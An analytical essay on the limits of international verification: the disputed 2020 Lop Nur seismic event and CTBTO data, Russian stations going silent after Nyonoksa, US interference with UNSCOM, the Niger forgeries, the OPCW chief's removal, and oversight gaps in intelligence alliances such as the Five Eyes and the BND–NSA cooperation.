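On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at a think tank in Washington that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur at 9:18 GMT. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that this data alone could not show their cause.

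Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the two events in its first statement, and suggests that Washington and the secretariat may have been in contact. A more ordinary explanation may be that the Reviewed Event Bulletin had left out the two events at 9:18. Kitov found only one event in the bulletin for that region and day, a larger one of magnitude 3.9 about 80 minutes later. Strictly speaking, Floyd's statements are compatible, since the first ruled out only events that looked like a nuclear test. But many readers would have taken it to mean that the stations had recorded nothing, and China had already used it in its own defence. The secretariat would have helped both sides more by publishing the small events and its doubts about them on 6 February.

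Yeaw became a little more cautious, telling the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that Makanchi had recorded a "probable explosion". According to the Star Tribune, he also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its test site in Nevada. Two days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the two small events the CTBTO had reported. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the American accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

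### What independent experts found

Because the network shares its recordings, experts outside both governments could examine the same signal. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compression waves and relatively weak shear waves. This pattern can indicate an explosion, which pushes outwards in all directions. In an earthquake, two bodies of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. But NORSAR cautioned that an earthquake can look similar to an explosion when only one good station has recorded it, and said that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the signal was weak.

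Relying on one station also makes the location uncertain. Seismologists can compare arrival times across several stations, but with only one they have to estimate the distance from the gap between the arrivals of the compression and shear waves, and the direction from small differences within the array. At 720 kilometres, a 5-degree error in direction moves the estimated source by more than 60 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that both lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, puts the source beneath the test site and says national stations outside the network recorded it too.

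SWP also makes the fullest public argument that the signal came from a nuclear test. The State Department estimates that an ordinary underground explosion of about 10 tonnes would have produced it, and NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes is similar. Setting off an explosion inside a cavity in hard rock can make it look 20 to 40 times smaller. If China did this, the actual yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which SWP considers too large for the conventional explosives that the treaty still allows in weapons experiments. SWP also suggests the second event might have been the cavity collapsing.

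The argument from size only works if there was a cavity. Without one, 10 tonnes of conventional explosives would explain the signal equally well, and a small earthquake might too. The suggested collapse is also doubtful, because a cavity should collapse where the explosion took place, not 60 kilometres away. The coordinates are too uncertain to rule out a collapse, but they don't support it either. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive, but thinks governments should take the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

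Kitov looked for more evidence by searching the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with recordings of earlier events from the same place. It can find events about ten times weaker than those the usual software finds. He found 30 events, and because most of them happened during working hours, he suggests that mines and other industry caused the majority. Analysts have not reviewed them, and he does not identify any as a nuclear test.

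In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of one group of tunnels, taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, and saw no significant changes. They add that China could have used another part of the large site, or left nothing visible from above.

The American government may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it had other intelligence. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a *Washington Post* report of 9 March that American intelligence agencies believe China has conducted a series of very small tests. Secret evidence may be sound, but other countries cannot check it the way NORSAR checked the seismic signal. No other government had confirmed the accusation when the Polish Institute of International Affairs published its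 assessment (PISM 2026).

A larger event is much easier to judge. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from across central Asia and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes there more than past nuclear tests. The ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so even the weakest of these tests moved the ground more than 100 times as much as the June 2020 event.

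The importance of the gap below 500 tonnes depends on who is testing. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests below 100 tonnes could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help it improve its designs. Such tests are most useful to a country already experienced with nuclear weapons.

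A tester can hide a larger explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. Kitov estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide around 1 kiloton. But the tester has to dig it, radioactive gas may escape through cracks in the rock, and nobody can be sure beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the blast. This uncertainty may deter some tests that the network would have missed. It does not justify Floyd's broader claim, in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), that if any state tests a new weapon "it will be known to all".

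### An inspection that nobody can order

If the treaty were in force, the United States could have asked China to explain the event, directly or through the CTBTO, and China would have had to respond. The United States could also have requested an on-site inspection. If enough members of a council of member states had voted for it, an international team would have searched for physical evidence near the source. Both countries have signed the treaty but refused to ratify it, so neither can use this procedure, which might have settled the question. In 2025 the American delegation at the United Nations said that the United States was not currently pursuing ratification (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*).

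An inspection might still have failed to settle it. The vote would have given both governments a reason to put pressure on council members, and the inspectors would have needed to know where to look. At a rehearsal in Hungary in 2024, inspectors had 382 square kilometres to search. A square that size is less than 20 kilometres across, too small to contain the CTBTO's coordinates for both of the 2020 events. Some of the most useful evidence would also have been lost, because certain radioactive gases decay within days or weeks, and an inspection requested in February 2026 would have started more than five years after the events.

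The CTBTO is preparing inspectors anyway. The Hungarian exercise involved more than 130 people from 42 countries and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment. In a CTBTO press release (2024), Floyd calls inspection essential because "definitive evidence can only be gained on the ground". A larger exercise in the Namibian desert, with 250 experts, runs until 20 November 2026. Africanews reports that it is only the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. These exercises can show whether a team can find evidence of a test in difficult terrain, but not whether a nuclear-armed state would let the team in.

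Governments could arrange visits without waiting for the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China inspect one another's test sites, much as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, according to SWP, but China and Russia declined.

### When a host's stations stop transmitting

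Host countries run the stations, so they can switch them off. The clearest case followed an explosion on 8 August 2019 at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The explosion killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Radionuclide stations could detect the material released, even though this was not a nuclear weapon test.

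Russia had seven such stations in the network. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the two nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. The CTBTO's simulation showed the radioactive cloud reaching Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. By 13 August, only two of the seven stations were still sending data, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Russia's Defence Ministry ran the stations and had also conducted the missile test (*Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*, Meduza, 2019), so it was in effect responsible for reporting on itself.

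Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. The calculation is evidence against five separate faults, but not against one fault in a shared communications system. Even so, an innocent fault is hard to believe, because the stations nearest the explosion stopped transmitting just as the cloud was due. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, instead argued that sending the data was voluntary and that weapons development was outside the CTBTO's mandate.

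The CTBTO in Vienna could easily see the outage and contacted the operators immediately. Its head at the time, Lassina Zerbo, discussed the missing data with reporters and published the simulation on Twitter. RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) reports that by 20 August two of the stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were working again and sending the missing readings. But for several days only the host country could have known what the stations had measured, so they lost their value as a prompt and independent source.

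Russia could not have hidden the explosion by withholding data. One seismic and three infrasound stations recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, says in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network is "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". He is probably right about the event, but the missile's contents were easier to conceal. The University of Vienna's reading of the simulation suggests that the cloud reached no station outside Russia until 18 August, when it arrived at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. By then it had been thinning for ten days, and much of its short-lived material had decayed. Russia's weather service later reported four isotopes that confirmed nuclear fission, though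 Pollack says they reveal little else about the engine.

The same tactic could be more effective after a small underground test. Neighbouring countries might record the vibrations, as Kazakhstan did in June 2020, but they would need radioactive traces to prove that the explosion was nuclear. If the host cut off data from its own air samplers and little gas drifted across the border, other governments could lack that proof.

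China's record has led to a similar argument. Its stations began sending data to Vienna only after Zerbo visited in August 2013, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*. They stopped in 2018 and resumed at the end of August 2019. An American report accused China of blocking the data, according to The Hindu, while a CTBTO spokeswoman linked the interruption to negotiations. The State Department says China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in a year that overlapped with the gap. The overlap doesn't prove that China conducted a test, but China might have found the accusation easier to answer if its stations had kept transmitting.

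A government can also weaken the network by withholding money. The network is funded by its member states, including the nuclear powers whose tests it is meant to detect. In August 2026, SWP reported that the United States had still not paid its contribution for the year, six months after using data from one of the network's stations to accuse China.

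## Weapons inspectors under pressure from powerful states, 1991–2003

International weapons inspectors depend on governments for experts, aircraft, intelligence and money, and governments also choose their directors. Each form of dependence gives a government a way to use inspectors for its own purposes or to punish them for an unwelcome finding. The United States was the most powerful party in three disputes of this kind between 1991 and 2003, two of them over Iraq.

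### Borrowed technicians in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq obeyed, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. National governments employed and paid most of UNSCOM's staff and lent it aircraft, including American U-2 spy planes.

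UNSCOM had good reasons to accept this help. Iraq was hiding weapons, and the UN had no satellites to look for them and no agents to recruit defectors. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) argued that the inspectors' success "has always depended on intelligence", and warned that they were running out of leads. UNSCOM also needed experts who could recognize a disguised missile plant, and many of them worked for governments that built missiles.

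As Iraq continued to obstruct the inspectors, they gradually turned to spying to find what it had hidden, according to Time's interviews with intelligence and military officials. In an operation code-named Shake the Tree, commercial scanners picked up the radio messages of Iraqis moving material away from the inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this eavesdropping. But these Iraqis belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the United States also learned about the people around him, which one American official called "a kind of windfall".

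Gellman (1999) revealed another operation that UNSCOM's leaders had not approved. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 weapons plants and research sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built the relays and, according to Gellman's sources, hid antennas inside them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwaves travel in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, so a relay near the beam can intercept messages that aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up. The messages helped American military planners and had little to do with forbidden weapons.

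The Americans told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA did tell their American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who would disclose very little about his work. Washington could withdraw the staff it lent, including those who asked awkward questions, and it eventually recalled the colonel.

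Ekeus did not believe Gellman's story, which relied on documents and unnamed officials. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and would have noticed anything odd. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had detected unexplained radio bursts from the ground when U-2 planes passed overhead, and spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their government's earlier denials. The hidden antennas are therefore likely but unproven, whereas the American government confirmed Shake the Tree.

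According to Gellman's sources, officials had considered the danger of discrediting the inspectors, but thought discovery unlikely and the intelligence worth the risk. They also wanted access to Iraqi communications that did not depend on a multinational body. The United States would get all the benefit of the secret antennas, while UNSCOM and any later inspectors would suffer much of the harm if somebody found them, and a government in that position will accept risks that the inspectors would refuse.

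### What UNMOVIC changed

By the autumn of 1998, UNSCOM faced accusations of American interference. In December it evacuated its staff from Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let the staff return. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported on 6 January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The next day, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials admitted receiving intelligence but called it a by-product of the inspections.

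The government's statements that week conflicted. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game* quotes a *New York Times* report in which officials said that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. On the day the *Times* report appeared, a high-ranking official told other reporters that the United States had not put its agents on UN teams. Gellman's article about the relays followed on 2 March.

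These reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return, but they appeared after the inspectors had left, so they cannot explain why Iraq shut them out. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and governments that wanted them back could no longer dismiss this as propaganda. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. According to people close to Butler, he said that if the allegations were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The bombing and a long quarrel over economic sanctions also helped keep inspectors out of Iraq for four years.

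In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour and none against, while Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*. Earlier that year a UN panel had urged using UN employees instead of borrowed experts wherever possible. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the reports of spying.

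UNMOVIC's organizational plan (United Nations (2000)) followed the panel's advice. The UN would employ most of the staff under Article 100 of its Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Outside specialists would complete UNMOVIC's training before working on UN contracts. Experts paid by a government could join only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Governments could still supply intelligence but could not expect any in return.

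According to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, the commission also had its own source of money, a small share of Iraq's oil export income, which the UN held in an escrow account. No member state could weaken the inspectors by refusing to pay its dues, and Iraq could not cut them off without giving up its own oil sales. Few other monitors could copy this arrangement, because it relied on the UN's control over a defeated country's exports.

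The new rules had drawbacks. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking their knowledge of Iraq with them. Governments that received nothing in return for their intelligence might share less of it. A UN contract also cannot change an inspector's loyalties or where he hopes to work next, though it does mean his government cannot order him home during a dispute.

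Governments kept control over the choice of chairman. Secretary-General Kofi Annan nominated Ekeus, but in January 2000 the Security Council failed to approve him. MEES's *Resolution 1284 Gets Off To A Bad Start* (2000) took this as a sign that France, Russia and China were no longer passive about Iraq. The job went to Hans Blix, another Swede, who had previously run the IAEA.

Under the new resolution, the Council would suspend sanctions after UNMOVIC and the IAEA had reported 120 days of full Iraqi cooperation, and an adverse report from the head of either body would end the suspension (United Nations (1999)). Each side therefore had a reason to prefer a lenient or a strict UNMOVIC chairman, depending on whether it wanted sanctions lifted or kept. Still, there is a case for letting the great powers choose the chairman. When Iraq denied the inspectors access, they could only appeal to the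 Council, and its leading members would have given little help to a chairman they distrusted.

### The uranium documents

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, while the United States was threatening war. That September the British government had claimed that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. In October the American intelligence agencies' joint assessment mentioned reports of a deal with Niger for up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, calling the claims "highly dubious" (Carnegie Endowment (2004)). President George W. Bush nevertheless repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003.

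On 6 January, Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work on Iraq, had asked the United States for details. A chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* traces what happened to the evidence. In October 2002 an Italian magazine journalist had given the American embassy in Rome copies of letters that appeared to record the sale. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. On 4 February 2003 the CIA sent copies to American diplomats in Vienna and New York and told them in a note that they could pass on the "information". The diplomats interpreted this broadly to include the documents themselves, which the vice president's staff found odd, and the IAEA's finding depended partly on that interpretation.

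Baute saw within a couple of hours that something was wrong with the documents, he recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The forger had mixed up letterheads and dates, copied signatures badly and used the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier, according to the Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*.

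The IAEA also checked the story behind the documents. Iraq and Niger both denied the sale. Iraq said that one of its officials had visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999, which might have started the rumour. Five inspectors questioned an Iraqi diplomat, Wissam al-Zahawie, about the visit. He told The Independent that the meeting was more of an interrogation. The agency then obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Outside experts agreed with the agency's conclusion.

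On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations unfounded. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) stated that the CIA did not dispute these findings.

The United States had supplied the documents, so the IAEA's independence lay in its ability to check them. Its staff had studied Iraq's nuclear programme since 1991 and could recognize a claim that did not fit what they knew. They read the documents in the original language, whereas the CIA's analysts received translations, which had removed the errors of format and grammar that pointed to forgery. The IAEA could also question both governments and compare the letters with real ones.

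Baute blames the American failure partly on analysts who shaped their work to please their superiors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because State Department analysts warned the CIA on 12 and 13 January, more than two weeks before Bush's speech, that the documents might be forgeries. They had doubts similar to Baute's but no way to publish them, whereas ElBaradei could report publicly to the Security Council without any government clearing his text.

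The affair also included a common-cause failure. In November 2002 a French official had told the State Department that his government believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This looked like support from a government that opposed the war. Baute later told the Americans that the French had based their view on the same documents and seemed "embarrassed" after looking at them again.

### Why the finding did not stop the war

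ElBaradei rejected other evidence besides the documents. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reported 218 inspections at 141 sites and no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. A team of centrifuge experts assembled by the agency concluded that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets. According to the CIA, reports about the tubes, magnets and machine tools mattered much more to its nuclear assessment than the uranium did, so the American case for war did not depend on the uranium. The IAEA's evidence also cast doubt on some of these reports, but it could not settle whether Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons, which were UNMOVIC's responsibility.

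The American argument also concerned the future. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said the threat would last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power (Cincotta, *Cheney*, 2003). Inspections could not answer that argument, because Iraq might rearm after the inspectors left. Three days earlier the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises Congress, had pointed out that judgements of Iraq's compliance might rest less on evidence than on assumptions about how useful inspections were.

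Even if the inspectors had convinced everyone else, they would have had no power over the American army. Secretary of State Colin Powell told NBC (2003) on 9 March that he was not sure there were the nine votes needed for a Security Council resolution setting a final deadline. The resolution never came to a vote. On 19 March Blix was still presenting the Council with a programme for further inspections, and the invasion began within a day. In September Cheney admitted that he had been wrong to say Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

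Of the five functions, the IAEA had considerable freedom in collecting, analysing and judging, but the United States could act alone. The IAEA's finding still gave other governments sound reasons to refuse their support, and it left a public record that people could later check the American claims against.

Inspectors should still accept intelligence from governments despite the forgery. In the same speech, ElBaradei asked states for more "actionable information". Baute says that tips had sent his teams to many places with no nuclear purpose. This did little harm in Iraq, because inspectors could go anywhere and an empty building was a useful result. If inspectors have to fight politically for each visit, a few bad tips could use up their credibility. A monitor can reduce the danger by asking for original documents, taking tips from several governments and finding out whether they share a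 source, but it still cannot examine intelligence that a government withholds.

### The removal of José Bustani

Eleven months before ElBaradei's speech, the United States had got the head of another inspectorate dismissed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a term ending in May 2005.

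On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. When he refused, the United States put a motion of no confidence in him to the OPCW's Executive Council on 21 March. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell well short of the required two-thirds of the council's members. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, to which all OPCW member states belong. On 22 April the conference voted to dismiss him with immediate effect. The 48 countries in favour were fewer than half of those taking part, but 43 abstained and only seven were willing to oppose the United States openly.

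The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, lack of transparency, negligence and damaging staff morale. Some members reportedly had doubts about his management as early as 2000, so the complaint may have had some basis. But the conference's decision cited only a "lack of confidence" in him. Bustani replied that members had given in to political pressure, and that the United States, a major contributor, had threatened to withhold its money if he stayed.

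He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal also hears employment disputes from other international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision and outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on 16 July 2003, rejected that argument and held that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act even if the reasons are political. If member states could dismiss the head of an organization whenever they liked, the judges wrote, its officials would be vulnerable "to pressures and to political change".

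The judges set the dismissal aside. They awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, along with 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. They found that the conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and had given him no fair procedure. They did not rule on whether the United States had threatened to withhold money, because their other findings were enough to decide the case.

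The ruling came almost 15 months after the dismissal. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within two months. Compensation may make members a little more careful next time, but 50,000 euros is a small sum to a powerful government that wants to replace the head of an inspectorate, and the organization pays it rather than that government.

Members do need some way to remove a bad director. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, notes that the head of an international organization is more than an ordinary employee, and that the judgment takes the law in new directions if it lets a court overrule the members' political choice. Members also provide the inspectorate's budget, and can reasonably object if they think a director is wasting it. In the villages Elinor Ostrom studied, the power to dismiss a guard helped keep him honest. That power works less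 well if one villager pays a large part of the guard's wages and can frighten the others into abstaining.

The tribunal proposed narrowing the power of removal so that members could dismiss a director only for grave misconduct, and only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. This would protect a director who had annoyed one powerful member, while still allowing the removal of one who had stolen from the organization. It would not protect the organization's funding, since a government could leave the director in office and stop paying for inspections.

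## Intelligence alliances whose members were meant to be separate

UNSCOM relied on national intelligence agencies, which also rely on one another. A country that cannot tap a distant cable or recruit an agent in a closed capital can get reports from a friendly agency that can. The agencies in an alliance are formally separate. Each has its own government and laws, and usually its own overseer, a committee, commissioner or court that checks whether the agency obeys those laws. But the agencies pool much of what they collect, while each overseer can examine only its own country's part. Several agencies can therefore act as a single agency without any overseer being able to examine the whole operation.

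### The Five Eyes and the third party rule

The closest of these alliances is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Sharing in a Complicated World*, it began with a secret wartime agreement between the United States and Britain to share signals intelligence, which comes mainly from intercepted communications. The other three countries joined in the decade after the war. Privacy International's *Intelligence Sharing Arrangements* (2018) describes governments exchanging all their raw intelligence by default, along with the methods for collecting it. The Five Eyes agencies share signals intelligence in roughly this way, though each can withhold some intelligence.

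The sharing depends on originator control, which agencies call the third party rule. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) sets out the rule: an agency that receives information may not pass it to a third party or use it for another purpose unless the agency that supplied it agrees. No court enforces this between countries, but agencies obey because a partner that broke the rule would soon receive less information. They also want the rule because it helps protect their sources. If Canada tells Britain what a foreign general said in a private meeting, anyone who reads the report may be able to work out who repeated it.

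The rule also gives the supplier some control over its allies. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to press its president to cooperate with peace talks. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the 'Five Eyes' intelligence-sharing alliance?* (2025) reports that France said it would continue to supply intelligence but that Britain might find this difficult because of Five Eyes constraints. Britain could disagree with the American decision and still need American consent to pass on a report containing American material.

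The largest supplier of intelligence can also threaten to expel a member. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026), from the Canadian research centre CIPS, says Canada faced such a threat in 2025 because it would not give in to President Trump's tariffs. Partners can in turn share less with the largest supplier. According to Particle News' *Netherlands scales back intelligence sharing with US*, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, which are outside the Five Eyes, said they were passing less to American agencies and deciding case by case what to share.

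### Why an overseer sees only half an exchange

Suppose the Norwegian service intercepts a call and sends the Dutch service a suspect's name and phone number. Norway's overseer can check whether the interception and the sharing were lawful, and the Dutch overseer can check what the Dutch service did with the details. But the Dutch overseer will probably never learn of an illegal interception, and the Norwegian overseer won't hear about any misuse by the Dutch.

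Overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland called this risk an "oversight gap" in a joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018). They pointed out that there is no gap if the overseers on both sides do their work thoroughly. But because of secrecy laws, each side's overseers can learn very little about whether the other's do.

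Originator control widens the gap if a country treats its overseer as a third party, because the overseer then needs a foreign agency's permission to read material in the files of the service it oversees. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* found eleven EU states whose laws let overseers examine cooperation with foreign services. France, Ireland and Spain excluded information that came from those services, and Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden limited oversight of it. Only Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Romania applied the same oversight to all international sharing.

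The secrecy also makes it harder for agencies to check each other's facts. An agency that receives matching reports from two partners may not know that both came from the same source, as with the French and American beliefs about uranium from Niger.

### Did agencies use partners to get round their own laws?

Arguments about intelligence alliances often mix up three claims: that agencies obtained from partners what they could not lawfully collect themselves, that they searched for information on a partner's behalf, and that the sharing was lawful and supervised. All three could be true of the same alliance, but each needs its own evidence.

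If two countries each protect only their own citizens from surveillance, their agencies could evade the law by spying on each other's citizens and swapping the results. The five European intelligence oversight bodies confirm that some countries give their nationals or residents more protection than foreigners, and that some overseers may examine exchanges only when they concern nationals or residents. This shows that agencies have the opportunity to evade the law through partners, but it does not show that they have done so.

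The clearest evidence that an agency asked its allies to spy on its own country's citizens comes from Canada. In 2013 a federal judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had asked Five Eyes partners to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad, and had kept this from the court that issued its warrants. A British case is weaker evidence. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, found that the rules for receiving American intercepts had been unlawful until December 2014 because too little about them was public. It did not find that British agencies had used the Americans to evade British law. Neither ruling shows a standing arrangement among the allies to spy on each other's citizens, though any national court would find it hard to discover one.

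### The NSA's search terms in Germany

The evidence that agencies search on a partner's behalf is much better. In April 2002 the American National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, made an agreement with Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. They worked together at Bad Aibling, a listening station in Bavaria, on traffic from satellite links and an internet hub. The NSA supplied "selectors", search terms such as phone numbers, email addresses and handset identity numbers.

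In the summer of 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents, newspapers reported that the joint operation had affected EU offices and people in Germany. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. In February 2015 the committee asked for evidence of what the BND knew about American spying on German targets, and the BND found several lists of selectors in its files. The government refused to give the committee the lists, but agreed to let Kurt Graulich, a former judge of the Federal Administrative Court, read them and report to the committee.

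According to Graulich's report, which the Bundestag published with secret material removed, BND staff loaded the NSA's selectors into databases and ran them through a three-stage filter meant to remove Germans and anything that harmed "German interests". They searched the traffic with the selectors that passed. The BND then filtered the intercepted messages again and sent the rest to the NSA.

The NSA supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers between 2002 and 2013, according to figures from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the blog telecomunetwork (2015) reproduces. Most of them concerned Afghanistan. The main list Graulich examined contained 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected, 36,164 for internet traffic and 2,918 for telephones. The BND rejected fewer than one selector in 200 if the two sets of figures are comparable, but they may not be, because one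 email address can appear on a list in several spellings.

The rejected selectors included some for German embassies, EU institutions, and members of European governments and parliaments. Some had been active for a time, but the filter had stopped others before anyone used them, so an entry on the list does not prove that the BND intercepted that person's messages. The list also doesn't show how many improper selectors the filter missed. A filter can recognize a German dialling code, but it cannot detect that an address at an American email company belongs to a French minister. The NSA did not give reasons for its selectors, so BND staff often had little basis for judging them. In 2015 the BND found another database of about 400,000 selectors from early 2005. Some related to European governments, and nobody could determine whether the BND had rejected them.

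Graulich's contract left him free to choose his methods and reach his own conclusions, and one section of his report deals with the NSA overstepping the agreed mission. But he worked for nearly four months in the BND's new building in Berlin, where a BND lawyer helped him with questions of substance and a BND engineer with the technology, and he based his description of the technical system on what the BND told him. When Rosemarie Will interviewed him for *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, she pointed out that the government had appointed and paid him against the opposition's wishes. He replied that the committee had made its decision with the votes of the governing parties.

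### Who could see the list

Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, sued the government for the lists. In October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the committee was in principle entitled to see them and that Graulich's report was not a substitute. But the United States regarded the committee as a third party and had not consented. The judges accepted that releasing the lists anyway could seriously damage German intelligence, noting that the Americans had already taken steps and announced further consequences. They ruled that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed the committee's right to the evidence. The G 10 committee, a German panel that oversees surveillance, had also sued for the list and lost because it lacked constitutional standing, according to Fox News' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets*.

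The American government therefore had a veto over evidence about its own conduct. The court had a serious reason, since the Americans might have stopped warning Germany about terrorist attacks. But the same reason will apply to any future inquiry, and it is strongest when the partner is most powerful. The German government may also have had its own secrets to protect. According to the German broadcaster DW, *Der Spiegel* reported that the BND had itself spied on the embassies and institutions of partner countries, including France and the United States.

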